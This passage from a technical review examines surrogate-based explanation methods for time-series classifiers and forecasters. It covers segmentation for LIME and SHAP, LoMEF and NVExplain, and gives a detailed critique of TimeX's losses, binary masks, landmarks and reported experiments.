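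Schlegel and colleagues conclude that their schemes improve explanations in most cases. At least one of the five beat equal-length windows in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but no single scheme did so in more than four, so a developer would have to know in advance which one to pick. They recommend the slopes scheme for long windows, but they tested only one dataset with long windows, on which it scored best for two of the three networks.

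Later evidence favours the simple choice of equal-length segments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods, including one from *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022). The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the others. These tests used Shapley values and classifiers, so the results may not hold for LIME and forecasters.

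Papadeas and colleagues also found that results depend on how a segment's score is assigned to its readings. If a segment of 20 readings has a score of 10, each reading can get the full 10, which makes the total 200, or an equal share of 0.5. Dividing the score improved the results most when segment lengths were very uneven.

### Statistical forecasters as local surrogates: LoMEF

A local surrogate can also be a forecasting model. Rajapaksha, Bergmeir and Hyndman (2021), in *LoMEF*, explain a neural network trained on many series at once, such as the electricity use of 300 Australian households. To explain its forecasts for one household, they fit a classical model, such as exponential smoothing or Prophet, to the network's one-step forecasts along that household's history. The explanation consists of the classical model's trend and its daily or weekly cycles, which are familiar to people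 who work with forecasts.

If the network has memorised the household's history, its past forecasts equal the data, and the surrogate explains the data instead of the network. Rajapaksha and colleagues therefore tried two versions that use artificial series. One separates a series into trend, seasonal cycle and remainder, shuffles blocks of the remainder and adds the parts back together. The other fits a model to the series and shuffles blocks of that model's errors. The network then forecasts these new series, and the surrogates learn from those forecasts.

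Two reasonable forecasts of the same series often look alike, so a close match between surrogate and network proves little on its own. Rajapaksha and colleagues compared how close each surrogate came to the network with how close the same type of classical model came when fitted to the real data. In the version without artificial series, the surrogate's forecasts were closer on average in all 17 combinations of dataset and classical model. With artificial series, however, a linear surrogate for weekly withdrawals from British cash machines was further from the network on average than the same linear model fitted to the real data.

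For weekly electricity use, all four surrogates came closer on average to the forecasts of the ordinary classical models than to those of the network they were supposed to explain. Their trends and cycles may therefore describe the classical models better than the network. The stability test does not resolve this, because it measured how much the surrogate's error varied over ten runs, not whether the trend and cycles stayed the same. *LIMREF*, by Rajapaksha and Bergmeir, later used rules instead of classical models to explain forecasts for electricity smart meters.

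### NVExplain's perturbations and weights

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) of NVIDIA try to produce more realistic variants and a better measure of closeness. They tested their method on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecaster, which used 512 past values to predict the next 72.

NVExplain makes variants in two ways. A block bootstrap builds a new series from short blocks of the old one, so the readings within each block keep their order. A Fourier perturbation splits the series into regular waves and changes their heights but not how often they repeat. These variants should look more like real data than a window with a stretch set to zero, although the joins between blocks can still create sudden jumps.

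For each variable and each of the 72 forecast steps, NVExplain fits a sparse linear model to the most recent 128 values. The explanation for tomorrow can therefore differ from the one for next month. The weight of variant $i$ is

$$w_i = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\lVert Z^{(i)} - Z^{(0)}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

where $Z^{(0)}$ is the list of numbers by which MOMENT represents the real window internally, $Z^{(i)}$ is the same for the variant, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Two windows count as close if MOMENT represents them similarly, even if many of their readings differ.

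To compute these weights, NVExplain needs the original model's internal representations as well as its forecasts, while LIME and TS-MULE need only the forecasts. A commercial forecasting service may not provide the internal representations. Li and colleagues write that the surrogate part can run on forecasts alone, but the developer would then have to replace the weights with another measure of closeness.

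NVExplain also has a simpler variant that uses no surrogate. It moves the look-back window forward one step at a time and measures how far MOMENT's internal representation shifts at each step. Each lag's score is a weighted sum of these shifts. Older shifts get less weight, but the weights decline more slowly for distant forecast steps. The full variant adds the linear surrogates.

### Where the surrogate made the explanation worse

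In the test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked lags with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if this changed the forecast by more than a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed on data about electricity transformers (ETTh1), weather, exchange rates (Exchange) and influenza-like illness (ILI). Attention here means the weights a network gives to parts of its input, and TimeSHAP estimates Shapley values for sequences.

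| Method | ETTh1 | Weather | Exchange | ILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.9 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Attention | 21.8 | 54.2 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 48.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 44.4 |
| NVExplain, simpler variant | 99.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 67.1 |
| NVExplain, full variant | 96.8 | 72.1 | 59.9 | 50.6 |

The simpler variant tied with TimeSHAP on ETTh1 and led on Exchange and Weather, but integrated gradients beat it by nine points on ILI. The simpler variant was much faster, taking about 10 seconds on ILI compared with 232 for integrated gradients. The full variant scored below the simpler one on every dataset. On Exchange, it trailed the simpler variant by 29 points and also scored below integrated gradients and TimeSHAP.

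Li and colleagues attribute the full variant's lower scores to approximation error, since a linear formula cannot follow a strongly curved relationship. They recommend the surrogate only where a linear fit is acceptable, but do not report how well their surrogates fitted MOMENT. The scores could also be lower because the surrogates learned from rearranged blocks and altered waves, while the test replaced readings with an average. A surrogate could therefore be accurate on the inputs it learned from and still score badly. A sparse model may also pick one of several nearly identical neighbouring readings, and replacing that one leaves the same information in the others.

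The simpler variant's high scores also call for caution. Its published formula adds a non-negative amount for each further step into the past, so a longer lag never scores lower than a shorter one, whatever the window or the forecaster. Yet the published map for the weather data concentrates on recent readings. Either the code differs from the formula or it numbers the lags in the opposite direction. If only the numbering differs, the method always ranks the most recent readings highest, and the comparison included no baseline that simply picks those readings.

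## How TimeX trains its surrogate

TimeX's surrogate is a neural network that starts as a copy of part of the original model, so it can approximate a highly nonlinear model, unlike NVExplain's linear surrogates. TimeX removes part of each series before the surrogate processes it, and the explanation is a map of how likely each reading is to be kept.

Queen and colleagues train TimeX's surrogate once on a whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each prediction it explains. TimeX then explains each new series with a single pass through one network.

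### One heartbeat, step by step

Take a one-second heartbeat slice of 360 readings that the original model labels as left bundle branch block. The original has two parts. An encoder $G$ turns the slice into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the slice inside the model. A predictor $F$ then turns the embedding into a probability for each class. TimeX leaves both parts unchanged and adds three networks:

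| Network | Starting point | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Generator $H^E$ | new | gives each reading a probability of staying in |
| Explanation encoder $G^E$ | copy of $G$ | turns the remaining readings into an embedding |
| Predictor $F^E$ | new | turns that embedding into class probabilities |

The generator is a transformer, a network that relates every position in a sequence to every other. It takes the whole slice as input and outputs 360 keep-probabilities, which form the attribution map. With several sensors, each time step of each sensor gets its own probability.

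TimeX then draws a random binary mask that keeps each reading with its assigned probability. The explanation encoder processes the remaining readings, and the new predictor gives the surrogate's label.

There are two ways to remove a reading. One replaces its value with a random one:

$$x^m = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot b, \qquad b_{t,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{t,k}, \sigma^2_{t,k})$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $x$ the series and $b$ the replacement values. Each replacement value is drawn from a normal distribution with the dataset's mean $\mu_{t,k}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{t,k}$ at time $t$ on sensor $k$. Each value on its own is therefore plausible for that moment, unlike a zero, which could look like a real reading of zero. But the draws are independent, so a long removed stretch becomes jagged noise.

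The other way works inside a transformer's attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions. TimeX computes the weights as usual and then sets those of the removed readings to zero:

$$\alpha^m = \left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\odot M\right)V$$

The network computes two sets of numbers, $Q$ and $K$, for each position, and the softmax turns a comparison of them into weights that add up to 1. $V$ holds the information to be averaged, and $d_k$ is a scaling constant.

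In this formula, a removed reading can still affect the surrogate. Suppose three readings have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask removes the first. The other two keep their weights of 0.3 and 0.2. If the first reading's weight had been four times as large before the softmax rescaled the weights, the other two weights would have been only 0.12 and 0.08. The surrogate would then receive a different input even though the kept readings were the same. Removing the reading before the softmax, a common alternative, would prevent this.

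### Why the masked series goes to a copy

Masked series would be out-of-distribution inputs for the original model. Queen and colleagues therefore copy the original encoder's weights into the explanation encoder and fine-tune it (continue its training) on masked series. A heartbeat with a gap, for example, is then a normal input for the surrogate.

The surrogate starts with weights copied from the original model, so it initially represents series as the original does. Fine-tuning then changes those weights, and only the training losses keep the surrogate close to the original. The surrogate could come to rely on different readings than the original does, as long as the losses stay low.

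Copying also requires access to the original model's architecture and weights. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts this as one of TimeX's main drawbacks, since many models used in practice are available only as black boxes.

TimeX is a post-hoc method for the original model, whose predictions the user wants explained. Queen and colleagues present it as a surrogate in their paper but call it an in-hoc explainer on their project page. The term "in-hoc" fits only the surrogate, which has the mask built in and makes its predictions from masked series.

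### Why the mask is binary

Dynamask's masks are continuous, so they can partly remove a reading. Queen and colleagues argue that this can give a misleading ranking, and illustrate it with a pattern in which one reading is larger than all the others.

Suppose one reading is 10 and another is 4. A continuous mask multiplies them by scores of 0.5 and 0.9, giving 5 and 3.6. The first is still larger, so the surrogate can recognise the pattern and predict the right class. But the mask wrongly ranks the second reading as more important, and the training losses do not penalise this.

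If two readings had keep-probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, binary masks would remove the first reading in half of the draws. In those draws, the pattern would usually disappear and the surrogate's predictions would get worse, so training would raise the first reading's keep-probability.

The drawback of binary masks is that they are hard to train. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. A reading that is either in or out does not change slightly. TimeX gets around this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which first draws a soft value between 0 and 1. For a choice between keeping and removing a reading with keep-probability $p$, it amounts to

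$$m = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \varepsilon}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$, which Queen and colleagues set to 1, controls how close the soft values come to 0 or 1. If $p$ is 0.7 and the noise happens to be 0.5, $m$ is about 0.79. If the noise is −1.5, $m$ is about 0.34. Over many draws, 70% of the soft values exceed 0.5.

A straight-through estimator then makes the mask binary. It rounds the 0.79 up to 1 before passing it to the surrogate, but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded. Training can therefore raise $p$ a little if keeping the reading reduced the loss.

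The gradient is approximate because it comes from a smooth calculation that the surrogate did not perform. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that straight-through estimators have little theoretical justification but work well in practice. In their tests, continuous masks recovered planted signals less well than binary ones. Yue's *Optimal Information Retention for Time-Series Explanations* also uses binary masks, but separates out the step that makes them binary to keep the gradients stable.

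### The two losses on the map

If TimeX only had to reproduce the original's behaviour, it could keep every reading and mark them all as important. A mask penalty discourages this by comparing each keep-probability with a target $r$ that the user chooses:

$$L_m = \sum_{t,k} \left[p_{t,k}\log\frac{p_{t,k}}{r} + (1-p_{t,k})\log\frac{1-p_{t,k}}{1-r}\right]$$

The table shows the penalty for a single reading at three keep-probabilities, for the two values of $r$ that Queen and colleagues used in their main experiments.

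| Keep-probability | Cost with $r = 0.5$ | Cost with $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

TimeX uses $r = 0.5$ for all but one dataset. With this setting, the penalty is zero only when the probability of keeping a reading is 0.5, and it is the same whether a reading is almost certainly removed or almost certainly kept. It therefore does not favour short explanations. Instead, the penalty makes information unreliable, because a reading with a probability of 0.5 is missing from half of the draws and the surrogate cannot depend on it. If the reading matters, raising its probability to 0.9 can reduce the other losses by more than the penalty adds.

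If a reading makes no difference, nothing in training pushes its score away from 0.5. In a map trained this way, a score of 0.5 may therefore mean that the surrogate does not need the reading at all. It does not mean that the reading is half as important as one with a score of 1. This does not affect a map's AUPRC, but a user looking at a single map could easily misread it.

A lower $r$ makes removal the default. Queen and colleagues suggest a lower $r$ when the important signal is likely to be sparse, and they used 0.1 for activity recognition. But when they varied $r$ on one artificial dataset, map quality was stable for $r$ above 0.4 and fell at low values.

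Another loss favours connected stretches over scattered points. This connection loss is the average jump in keep-probability from one time step to the next:

$$L_{con} = \frac{1}{T \times d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{(p_{t,k}-p_{t+1,k})^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps and $d$ the number of sensors. Suppose a map for six readings alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. It has five jumps of 0.8, so its connection loss is 4/6, or about 0.67. A map with three scores of 0.9 followed by three of 0.1 has only one jump and a loss of about 0.13. The mask penalty is the same for both.

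Connected maps are easier to read, but the loss that connects them can also raise the score of a reading that is unnecessary for the surrogate's prediction, because it lies between two necessary ones. An unbroken highlighted stretch is therefore weak evidence that every reading in it mattered. The loss compares only neighbouring time steps on the same sensor, so it does not make scores more similar across related sensors. Queen and colleagues switched the loss off for activity recognition.

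### Model behaviour consistency

The losses on the map do not make the surrogate behave like the original. For that, TimeX mainly relies on model behaviour consistency, which requires series that are close together in the original's embedding space to be close in the surrogate's as well, and series that are far apart to stay far apart:

$$L_{MBC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D_Z(z_i,z_j)-D_{Z^E}(z_i^E,z_j^E)\big)^2$$

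Here $z_i$ is the original's embedding of the full series $i$, $z_i^E$ is the surrogate's embedding of the masked version, and $N$ is the number of series in a training batch. $D_Z$ and $D_{Z^E}$ measure how two embeddings are related. Queen and colleagues use cosine similarity for both, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.

Suppose a batch contains two heartbeats with the same fault, A and B, and a normal one, C:

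| Pair | Similarity in the original | Similarity in the surrogate | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.05. The formula counts each pair in both orders, which doubles the sum to 0.10, and also compares each heartbeat with itself, which adds nothing. Dividing by the nine ordered pairs gives a loss of about 0.011. Most of the loss comes from B and C, which the surrogate places too close together. Training would adjust the mask, the encoder or both to separate them.

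TimeX's loss matches the similarities between embeddings, which leaves the surrogate more freedom than requiring each of its embeddings to equal the original's. For instance, rotating all the surrogate's embeddings together changes none of the similarities. Queen and colleagues reject the simpler, stricter loss because the embedding of an explanation may need to represent things that the original's embedding of the full series does not.

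They also argue that matching embeddings captures more of the original model's behaviour than matching predictions alone. The original may give two heartbeats the same label but represent them differently, perhaps because their faults look different. A mask that preserved only the label could erase that difference. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, often by matching several of its layers as well as its final output.

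The loss is less informative when the original's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. If the similarities for the three pairs were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, a surrogate that gave every heartbeat the same embedding would have a loss of only about 0.0003. This is far lower than the loss of the surrogate in the table, even though the identical embeddings would not distinguish the heartbeats at all.

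Queen and colleagues took precautions against this problem. For three of their eight datasets, including the heartbeats, they trained the original classifier with normalised embeddings, which they use to prevent a poor embedding space when they see one collapse. This requires training the original model, so it isn't an option for someone who needs to explain a finished one. For two datasets, they also divided the loss by the variance of the original's distances, which makes small differences between series count for more.

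### The label loss as printed

In their definition of model behaviour consistency, Queen and colleagues also require the surrogate's prediction for each series to be close to the original's. The loss they print for this, called label consistency, does something else:

$$L_{LC} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(D_{JS}\big(F(z_i)\,\|\,F(z_j)\big)-D_{JS}\big(F^E(z_i^E)\,\|\,F^E(z_j^E)\big)\Big)^2$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The formula compares how much the original's predictions differ between two series with how much the surrogate's predictions differ between the same two series. It does not compare the two models' predictions for a single series.

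As a result, a surrogate can mix up the classes without any penalty. Suppose the original and the surrogate give these probabilities:

| | Original: normal | Original: faulty | Surrogate: normal | Surrogate: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Heartbeat B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The surrogate gives both heartbeats the wrong label. But the divergence between A and B is about 0.28 in both models, so the loss is zero. Comparing the two models directly would have given a divergence of 0.37 for heartbeat A and 0.19 for B.

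With three classes, there are six ways to assign the labels, and this loss cannot distinguish the right one from the other five. Behaviour consistency doesn't help, because it compares embeddings, and the surrogate's predictor could swap the labels afterwards. None of the losses uses the true labels. The surrogate's predictor might start with the right assignment if its weights were copied from the original predictor, but Queen and colleagues describe copying only the encoder.

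A surrogate with swapped labels could still produce good maps, because the readings that separate normal from faulty beats are the same whatever the two classes are called. The error would therefore show up in a count of how often the two models give the same label, but not in a planted-signal test.

The problem may be in the printed formula rather than the experiments. Liu and colleagues describe TimeX as training its copy to match the original's prediction for the full series, which implies a direct comparison. Their own label loss is also a direct comparison, although they say it uses the same divergence as TimeX. They know TimeX's code well, having built their own on it, and their repository includes a switch that turns their system back into TimeX.

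The public code repository for *TimeX* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) has the model in bc_model.py and the behaviour-consistency loss in loss_cl.py. The loss a user gets depends on this code, so anyone who trains TimeX on their own model should check that the label loss compares the surrogate's prediction with the original model's for each series.

The same question arises in forecasting. To adapt TimeX to a forecaster, Queen and colleagues built the embeddings from the hidden states of the forecaster's decoder, the part that produces the forecast, and replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with squared error. If the loss still compared pairs, it could miss a constant error. Suppose the original model forecasts sales of 100 and 120 for two shops, and the surrogate forecasts 150 and 170. In both models, the forecasts for the two shops differ by 20, so the loss would be zero even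 though the surrogate's forecasts are 50 higher than the original's.

### Combining the losses

TimeX trains the generator, the explanation encoder and the new predictor together on a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{MBC} + \lambda_{LC}L_{LC} + \lambda_E\,(L_m + \lambda_{con}L_{con})$$

Queen and colleagues set $\lambda_{LC}$ to 1 and $\lambda_E$ to 2 on every dataset, and $\lambda_{con}$ to 2 on all but the activity data. These weights are hard to interpret from the formulas because the mask penalty and the label loss are sums, while the other two losses are averages. With $r = 0.5$, the mask penalty for a 360-reading slice could reach about 250, but the connection loss is always below 1. Someone who reimplemented TimeX from the paper and averaged the mask penalty too would make the connection loss far more influential, and could get noticeably different maps with the same weights.

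### What a user can read from the map

The map is readable, but the TimeX surrogate behind it is about as hard to understand as the original model because its encoder has the same architecture. In De Felice and colleagues' terms, the surrogate is still structurally opaque. A user can learn which readings tend to reach it, but not how it turns them into a label.

For example, doctors recognise bundle branch block from the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the heart signal when the main chambers contract. A good map would highlight the spike, but it would not show whether the surrogate responded to its width, height or shape. Keep-probabilities also have no sign, so unlike Shapley values, they cannot show that a reading made a label less likely. They show only that the reading was useful for reproducing the original model's behaviour.

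The map is even coarser for a forecasting model, because the generator produces one map per series. A seven-day sales forecast would have the same map for all seven days.

The generator is itself an opaque network that processes the complete series before choosing which readings to keep, so a removed reading can influence which others remain. This allows signalling, in which the form of an explanation reveals the prediction without showing the evidence for it. Liu and colleagues designed TimeX++ partly to prevent this.

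### Landmarks

TimeX provides landmarks, which are points in the surrogate's embedding space that each represent a group of similar explanations. A hospital could use them to summarise thousands of heartbeat maps. Queen and colleagues used 50 landmarks on every dataset and initialised them with the embeddings of randomly chosen series.

During training, TimeX matches each explanation to a nearby landmark:

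$$A(z_i^E; L) = \text{GS}\big(\text{softmax}(s(\text{sg}(z_i^E), L))\big)\,L$$

In this formula, $L$ is the list of landmarks, $s$ measures how similar the explanation's embedding is to each of them, and GS uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick to select one. TimeX then computes the behaviour-consistency loss again, with the selected landmarks in place of the surrogate's embeddings. To keep this loss low, the landmarks have to preserve the original model's relationships between series even though many series share the same landmark. The stop-gradient, sg, ensures that this loss updates only the landmarks and not the explanations.

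Some landmarks end up far from most explanations, so Queen and colleagues count how many explanations each landmark is nearest to and discard the landmarks with too few. A landmark is only a list of numbers, so a user interprets it by looking at the explained series closest to it. Queen and colleagues show the three nearest examples for each of two heartbeat landmarks. The examples around one landmark resemble each other and clearly differ from those around the other.

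The TimeX paper also tested the landmarks more systematically. It took the ten landmarks with the most explanations nearby and compared the highlighted parts of the five heartbeats closest to each. These parts were more alike than those of randomly chosen heartbeats, but that is an easy test for any grouping method to pass.

A stricter test compared the landmarks with k-means, a standard clustering method, using 50 groups for each. The researchers used normalised mutual information to measure how well the groups matched the true heartbeat classes, where 0 means unrelated groupings and 1 means identical ones. The landmarks scored 0.191, k-means 0.147 and randomly chosen points 0.109. Even a good method would score well below 1, because 50 groups cannot exactly match a handful of classes. But the landmarks' small lead over random points suggests that knowing a heartbeat's nearest landmark is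 little help in predicting its class.

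## What the TimeX experiments show

Queen and colleagues tested TimeX in 2023 on eight classification datasets and tried it briefly on a forecaster. On most datasets with a known signal, its maps recovered that signal better than those of five other methods, though TimeX++ scored higher a year later. The later papers are not an independent check on TimeX, because Liu and colleagues print the 2023 scores for TimeX and its competitors unchanged, and Zheng and colleagues give the same scores with fewer decimals.

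### The datasets

Four of the datasets are artificial, each with 5,000 training series and 1,000 test series. In one of them, FreqShapes, the direction and spacing of spikes define the class.

In SeqComb-UV, each series has 200 time steps of background noise. In three of the four classes, the values also rise or fall over two separate stretches of 10 to 20 steps. One class has two rising stretches, another has two falling stretches, a third has one of each, and the fourth has only noise. A network that detects only one rising stretch can't distinguish the first class from the third, so it needs both stretches. The two stretches cover about 30 of the 200 steps, so a random map would have an AUPRC of about 0.15.

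SeqComb-MV has the same classes but four variables, and each stretch falls on a randomly chosen variable. Only about 30 of the 800 inputs carry the signal, so a random map would score about 0.04. In LowVar, one of two variables contains a stretch where the values barely move from −1.5 or 1.5. The class depends on which variable contains the stretch and which of the two values it stays near.

Queen and colleagues took these designs partly from Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), whose experiments *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* cites as a warning about planted signals. Queen and colleagues included a class without a pattern in the SeqComb datasets and checked that the original models were accurate. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.94 and 0.98. The models therefore probably used the planted signals.

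The other four datasets are the heartbeats, one-second brain recordings from 500 people with or without a seizure, motion-sensor readings from eight people doing eight everyday activities, and sensor readings from boilers with or without a faulty valve. The boiler data come from simulations, although Queen and colleagues list them as real-world data. Of these four, only the heartbeats have a signal to compare the maps with, and that signal comes from medical knowledge.

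### Recovering the known signals

The comparison included integrated gradients, Dynamask and three other methods. WinIT removes readings, fills the gaps with plausible values and measures how the prediction changes over time. CoRTX trains a network to approximate Shapley values. Saliency-guided training (SGT) changes how the classifier itself learns. The table gives the AUPRC of each method's maps for transformer classifiers.

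| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| CoRTX | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.363 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| SGT | 0.531 | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.345 | 0.314 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |

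TimeX's lead was largest on SeqComb-MV, where it scored 0.688 and the next-best method scored 0.489. On LowVar, it practically tied with integrated gradients, since the gap of 0.002 is smaller than either method's standard error.

Integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, beat Dynamask and WinIT on all five datasets, although both were designed for time series. Dynamask removes readings by blurring them towards their neighbours, which hardly changes a stretch that is already almost flat. This may explain its very low score on LowVar.

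The comparison may have favoured TimeX in two ways. Queen and colleagues ran the other methods with their developers' recommended settings, but chose TimeX's learning rate and training length separately for each dataset. TimeX's connection loss also favours unbroken stretches, which is the form the signal takes in every dataset in the table except FreqShapes, where it is repeated spikes. TimeX led there too, but its advantage could be smaller when the evidence is scattered over single readings. Queen and colleagues did not test TimeX without the connection loss on any of these five datasets.

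### What each part of the training adds

To test whether TimeX needs both consistency losses, Queen and colleagues trained it with each one alone. The table again gives the AUPRC.

| Dataset | Behaviour consistency only | Label consistency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.232 | 0.263 | 0.832 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.688 |
| Heartbeats | 0.162 | 0.370 | 0.472 |

Queen and colleagues take the jump as support for matching embeddings as well as predictions. But the single-loss scores of about 0.08 on SeqComb-MV are close to the 0.04 of a random map, so training with one loss seems to have failed almost completely. With one consistency loss removed, the other may have been too weak to outweigh the mask penalty, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting the weights to compensate. The results show that the two losses work well together at the chosen weights, but either might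 work better alone at other weights.

The benefit of adding behaviour consistency also depended on the dataset. It raised the AUPRC by 0.57 on FreqShapes and by 0.10 on the heartbeat data, where label consistency alone scored about as well as CoRTX.

Another experiment replaced behaviour consistency with SimCLR, a standard loss that pulls the surrogate's embedding of a masked series towards the original model's embedding of the same series and away from those of 32 others. The AUPRC fell from 0.832 to 0.701 on FreqShapes and from 0.688 to 0.665 on SeqComb-MV. On the heartbeats it rose from 0.472 to 0.477, although average precision over all thresholds fell from 0.57 to 0.49. FreqShapes was the only dataset of the three where matching the relationships between series gave a much higher AUPRC than matching each series directly.

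Binary masks helped more consistently. Compared with continuous masks, they raised the AUPRC by 0.16 on FreqShapes, 0.12 on SeqComb-MV and 0.07 on the heartbeats.

### Other kinds of network

Queen and colleagues repeated three of the tests with two other types of classifier, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). An LSTM processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory from step to step; this one ran in both directions. A CNN slides small filters along the series. Each table cell gives TimeX's AUPRC followed by that of integrated gradients.

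| Dataset | Transformer | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.832 / 0.752 | 0.997 / 0.928 | 0.994 / 0.996 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 / 0.330 | 0.130 / 0.237 | 0.702 / 0.598 |
| Heartbeats | 0.472 / 0.418 | 0.606 / 0.504 | 0.784 / 0.495 |

TimeX did not converge for the LSTM on SeqComb-MV, meaning its training never settled on a good solution. It scored 0.130, the lowest of the four methods tested, while WinIT scored highest at 0.352. Queen and colleagues point out that no method did well there. They don't report the LSTM's accuracy, so the LSTM may not have learned the planted signal properly.

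According to the paper's abstract, TimeX ranked first or second on every measure and dataset. That is true for the transformers but not for this LSTM. The tests on the LSTMs and CNNs also left out CoRTX and SGT, TimeX's two strongest competitors on SeqComb-MV when the model was a transformer.

Integrated gradients scored slightly higher than TimeX for the CNN on FreqShapes, but both scores were nearly perfect. TimeX scored 0.434 on a version of SeqComb-MV with about 15% of the time steps missing at random, compared with 0.286 for integrated gradients, the only other method tested.

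### What the heartbeat scores measure

The heartbeat scores measure how well a map picks out the QRS complex, the spike doctors use to recognise bundle branch block. Queen and colleagues located it with NeuroKit, a software package for physiological signals, and scored only the beats with a block. According to the guidelines summarised in *Understanding LOT-CRT*, the complex should last more than 120 milliseconds in a left bundle branch block. That is at least 43 of the 360 readings, so a random map would score roughly 0.12 on a slice with one such beat, well below TimeX's 0.472.

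But this is only indirect evidence about the classifier. NeuroKit's own output would get a perfect score, although the program never uses the classifier. The score measures how well a map marks the part of the beat that matters to doctors, but the classifier may have used something else.

For example, the same guidelines say that in a left bundle branch block, the later part of the beat, including the T wave, should point in the opposite direction from the QRS complex. A classifier could use this too, and a map that faithfully marked the T wave would then score lower. Networks may also use different parts of the beat than doctors do. Doctors usually recognise long QT syndrome, another heart condition, from the T wave, but the network in *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features* seemed to rely mostly on the start of the QRS complex. That finding is uncertain because it comes from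 an attribution map.

A heartbeat classifier can also learn to recognise patients. The 92,511 slices come from 47 people. *An Automated System for ECG Arrhythmia Detection Using Machine Learning Techniques* warns that accuracy looks too good when beats from the same patient are in both the training and the test data. According to *A hybrid method for heartbeat classification via convolutional neural networks*, this happens because the classifier learns the patient's characteristics. If most of the beats with a left bundle branch block came from a few people, a classifier could identify those beats by any peculiarity of those people's heart signals. Queen and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which rotates the data used for testing, but they do not mention keeping each patient's slices in the same fold.

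Results for different networks show that the score is ambiguous. Measured against the same QRS complexes, TimeX scored 0.472 for the transformer and 0.784 for the CNN. TimeX may have explained the CNN better, or the CNN may have relied more on the QRS complex, with both sets of maps equally faithful.

A useful check would be to randomise the classifier's weights and see whether the maps change. *Signal or noise?* cites image studies in which some attribution methods produced nearly identical maps after this was done. Queen and colleagues mention this weakness of earlier methods but do not report such a test for TimeX.

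Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest measuring each part's importance directly, by building artificial data from which a part can be removed cleanly and recording how much the model's output changes. In FreqShapes, this would mean regenerating a series without one of its spikes. The target for the map would then come from the classifier's own behaviour.

### Removing readings

Queen and colleagues used the occlusion test on the seizure, activity and boiler data, removing the lowest-ranked readings. They measured the original model's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). TimeX did at least as well as Dynamask on all three datasets, and on the boiler data the AUROC was 27.8% higher on average with TimeX. The comparison did not include integrated gradients, the strongest competitor in most of the planted-signal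 tests. It also gave altered series to the original model, which TimeX's design avoids.

Liu and colleagues later removed the 10% of readings that each map ranked highest, so a lower AUROC meant a better map. The results for TimeX and Dynamask were mixed:

| Data | Replacement | TimeX | Dynamask | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | average | 0.749 | 0.778 | 0.979 |
| Activity | zero | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.979 |
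| Seizures | average | 0.852 | 0.816 | 0.939 |
| Seizures | zero | 0.454 | 0.361 | 0.940 |
| Boiler | average | 0.563 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| Boiler | zero | 0.416 | 0.555 | 0.895 |

TimeX did better on the activity and boiler data, and Dynamask did better on the seizure data. On the seizure data, the choice of replacement value mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Using zeros instead of averages lowered TimeX's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.454.

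### The missing agreement figure

Queen and colleagues never report how often the surrogate predicts the same label as the original model. They list the original models' accuracy but not the surrogates'. Their other tests don't measure this agreement either, because the planted-signal tests score only the map and the occlusion tests run only the original model.

Agreement with the original model is the most basic measure of a surrogate's fidelity. Raykar and colleagues checked it for their simpler surrogates, as did Zhao and Ma. TimeX's label loss, as printed, does not penalise a surrogate for swapping the classes, so an agreement figure would also have helped to show whether the experiments used that version of the loss.

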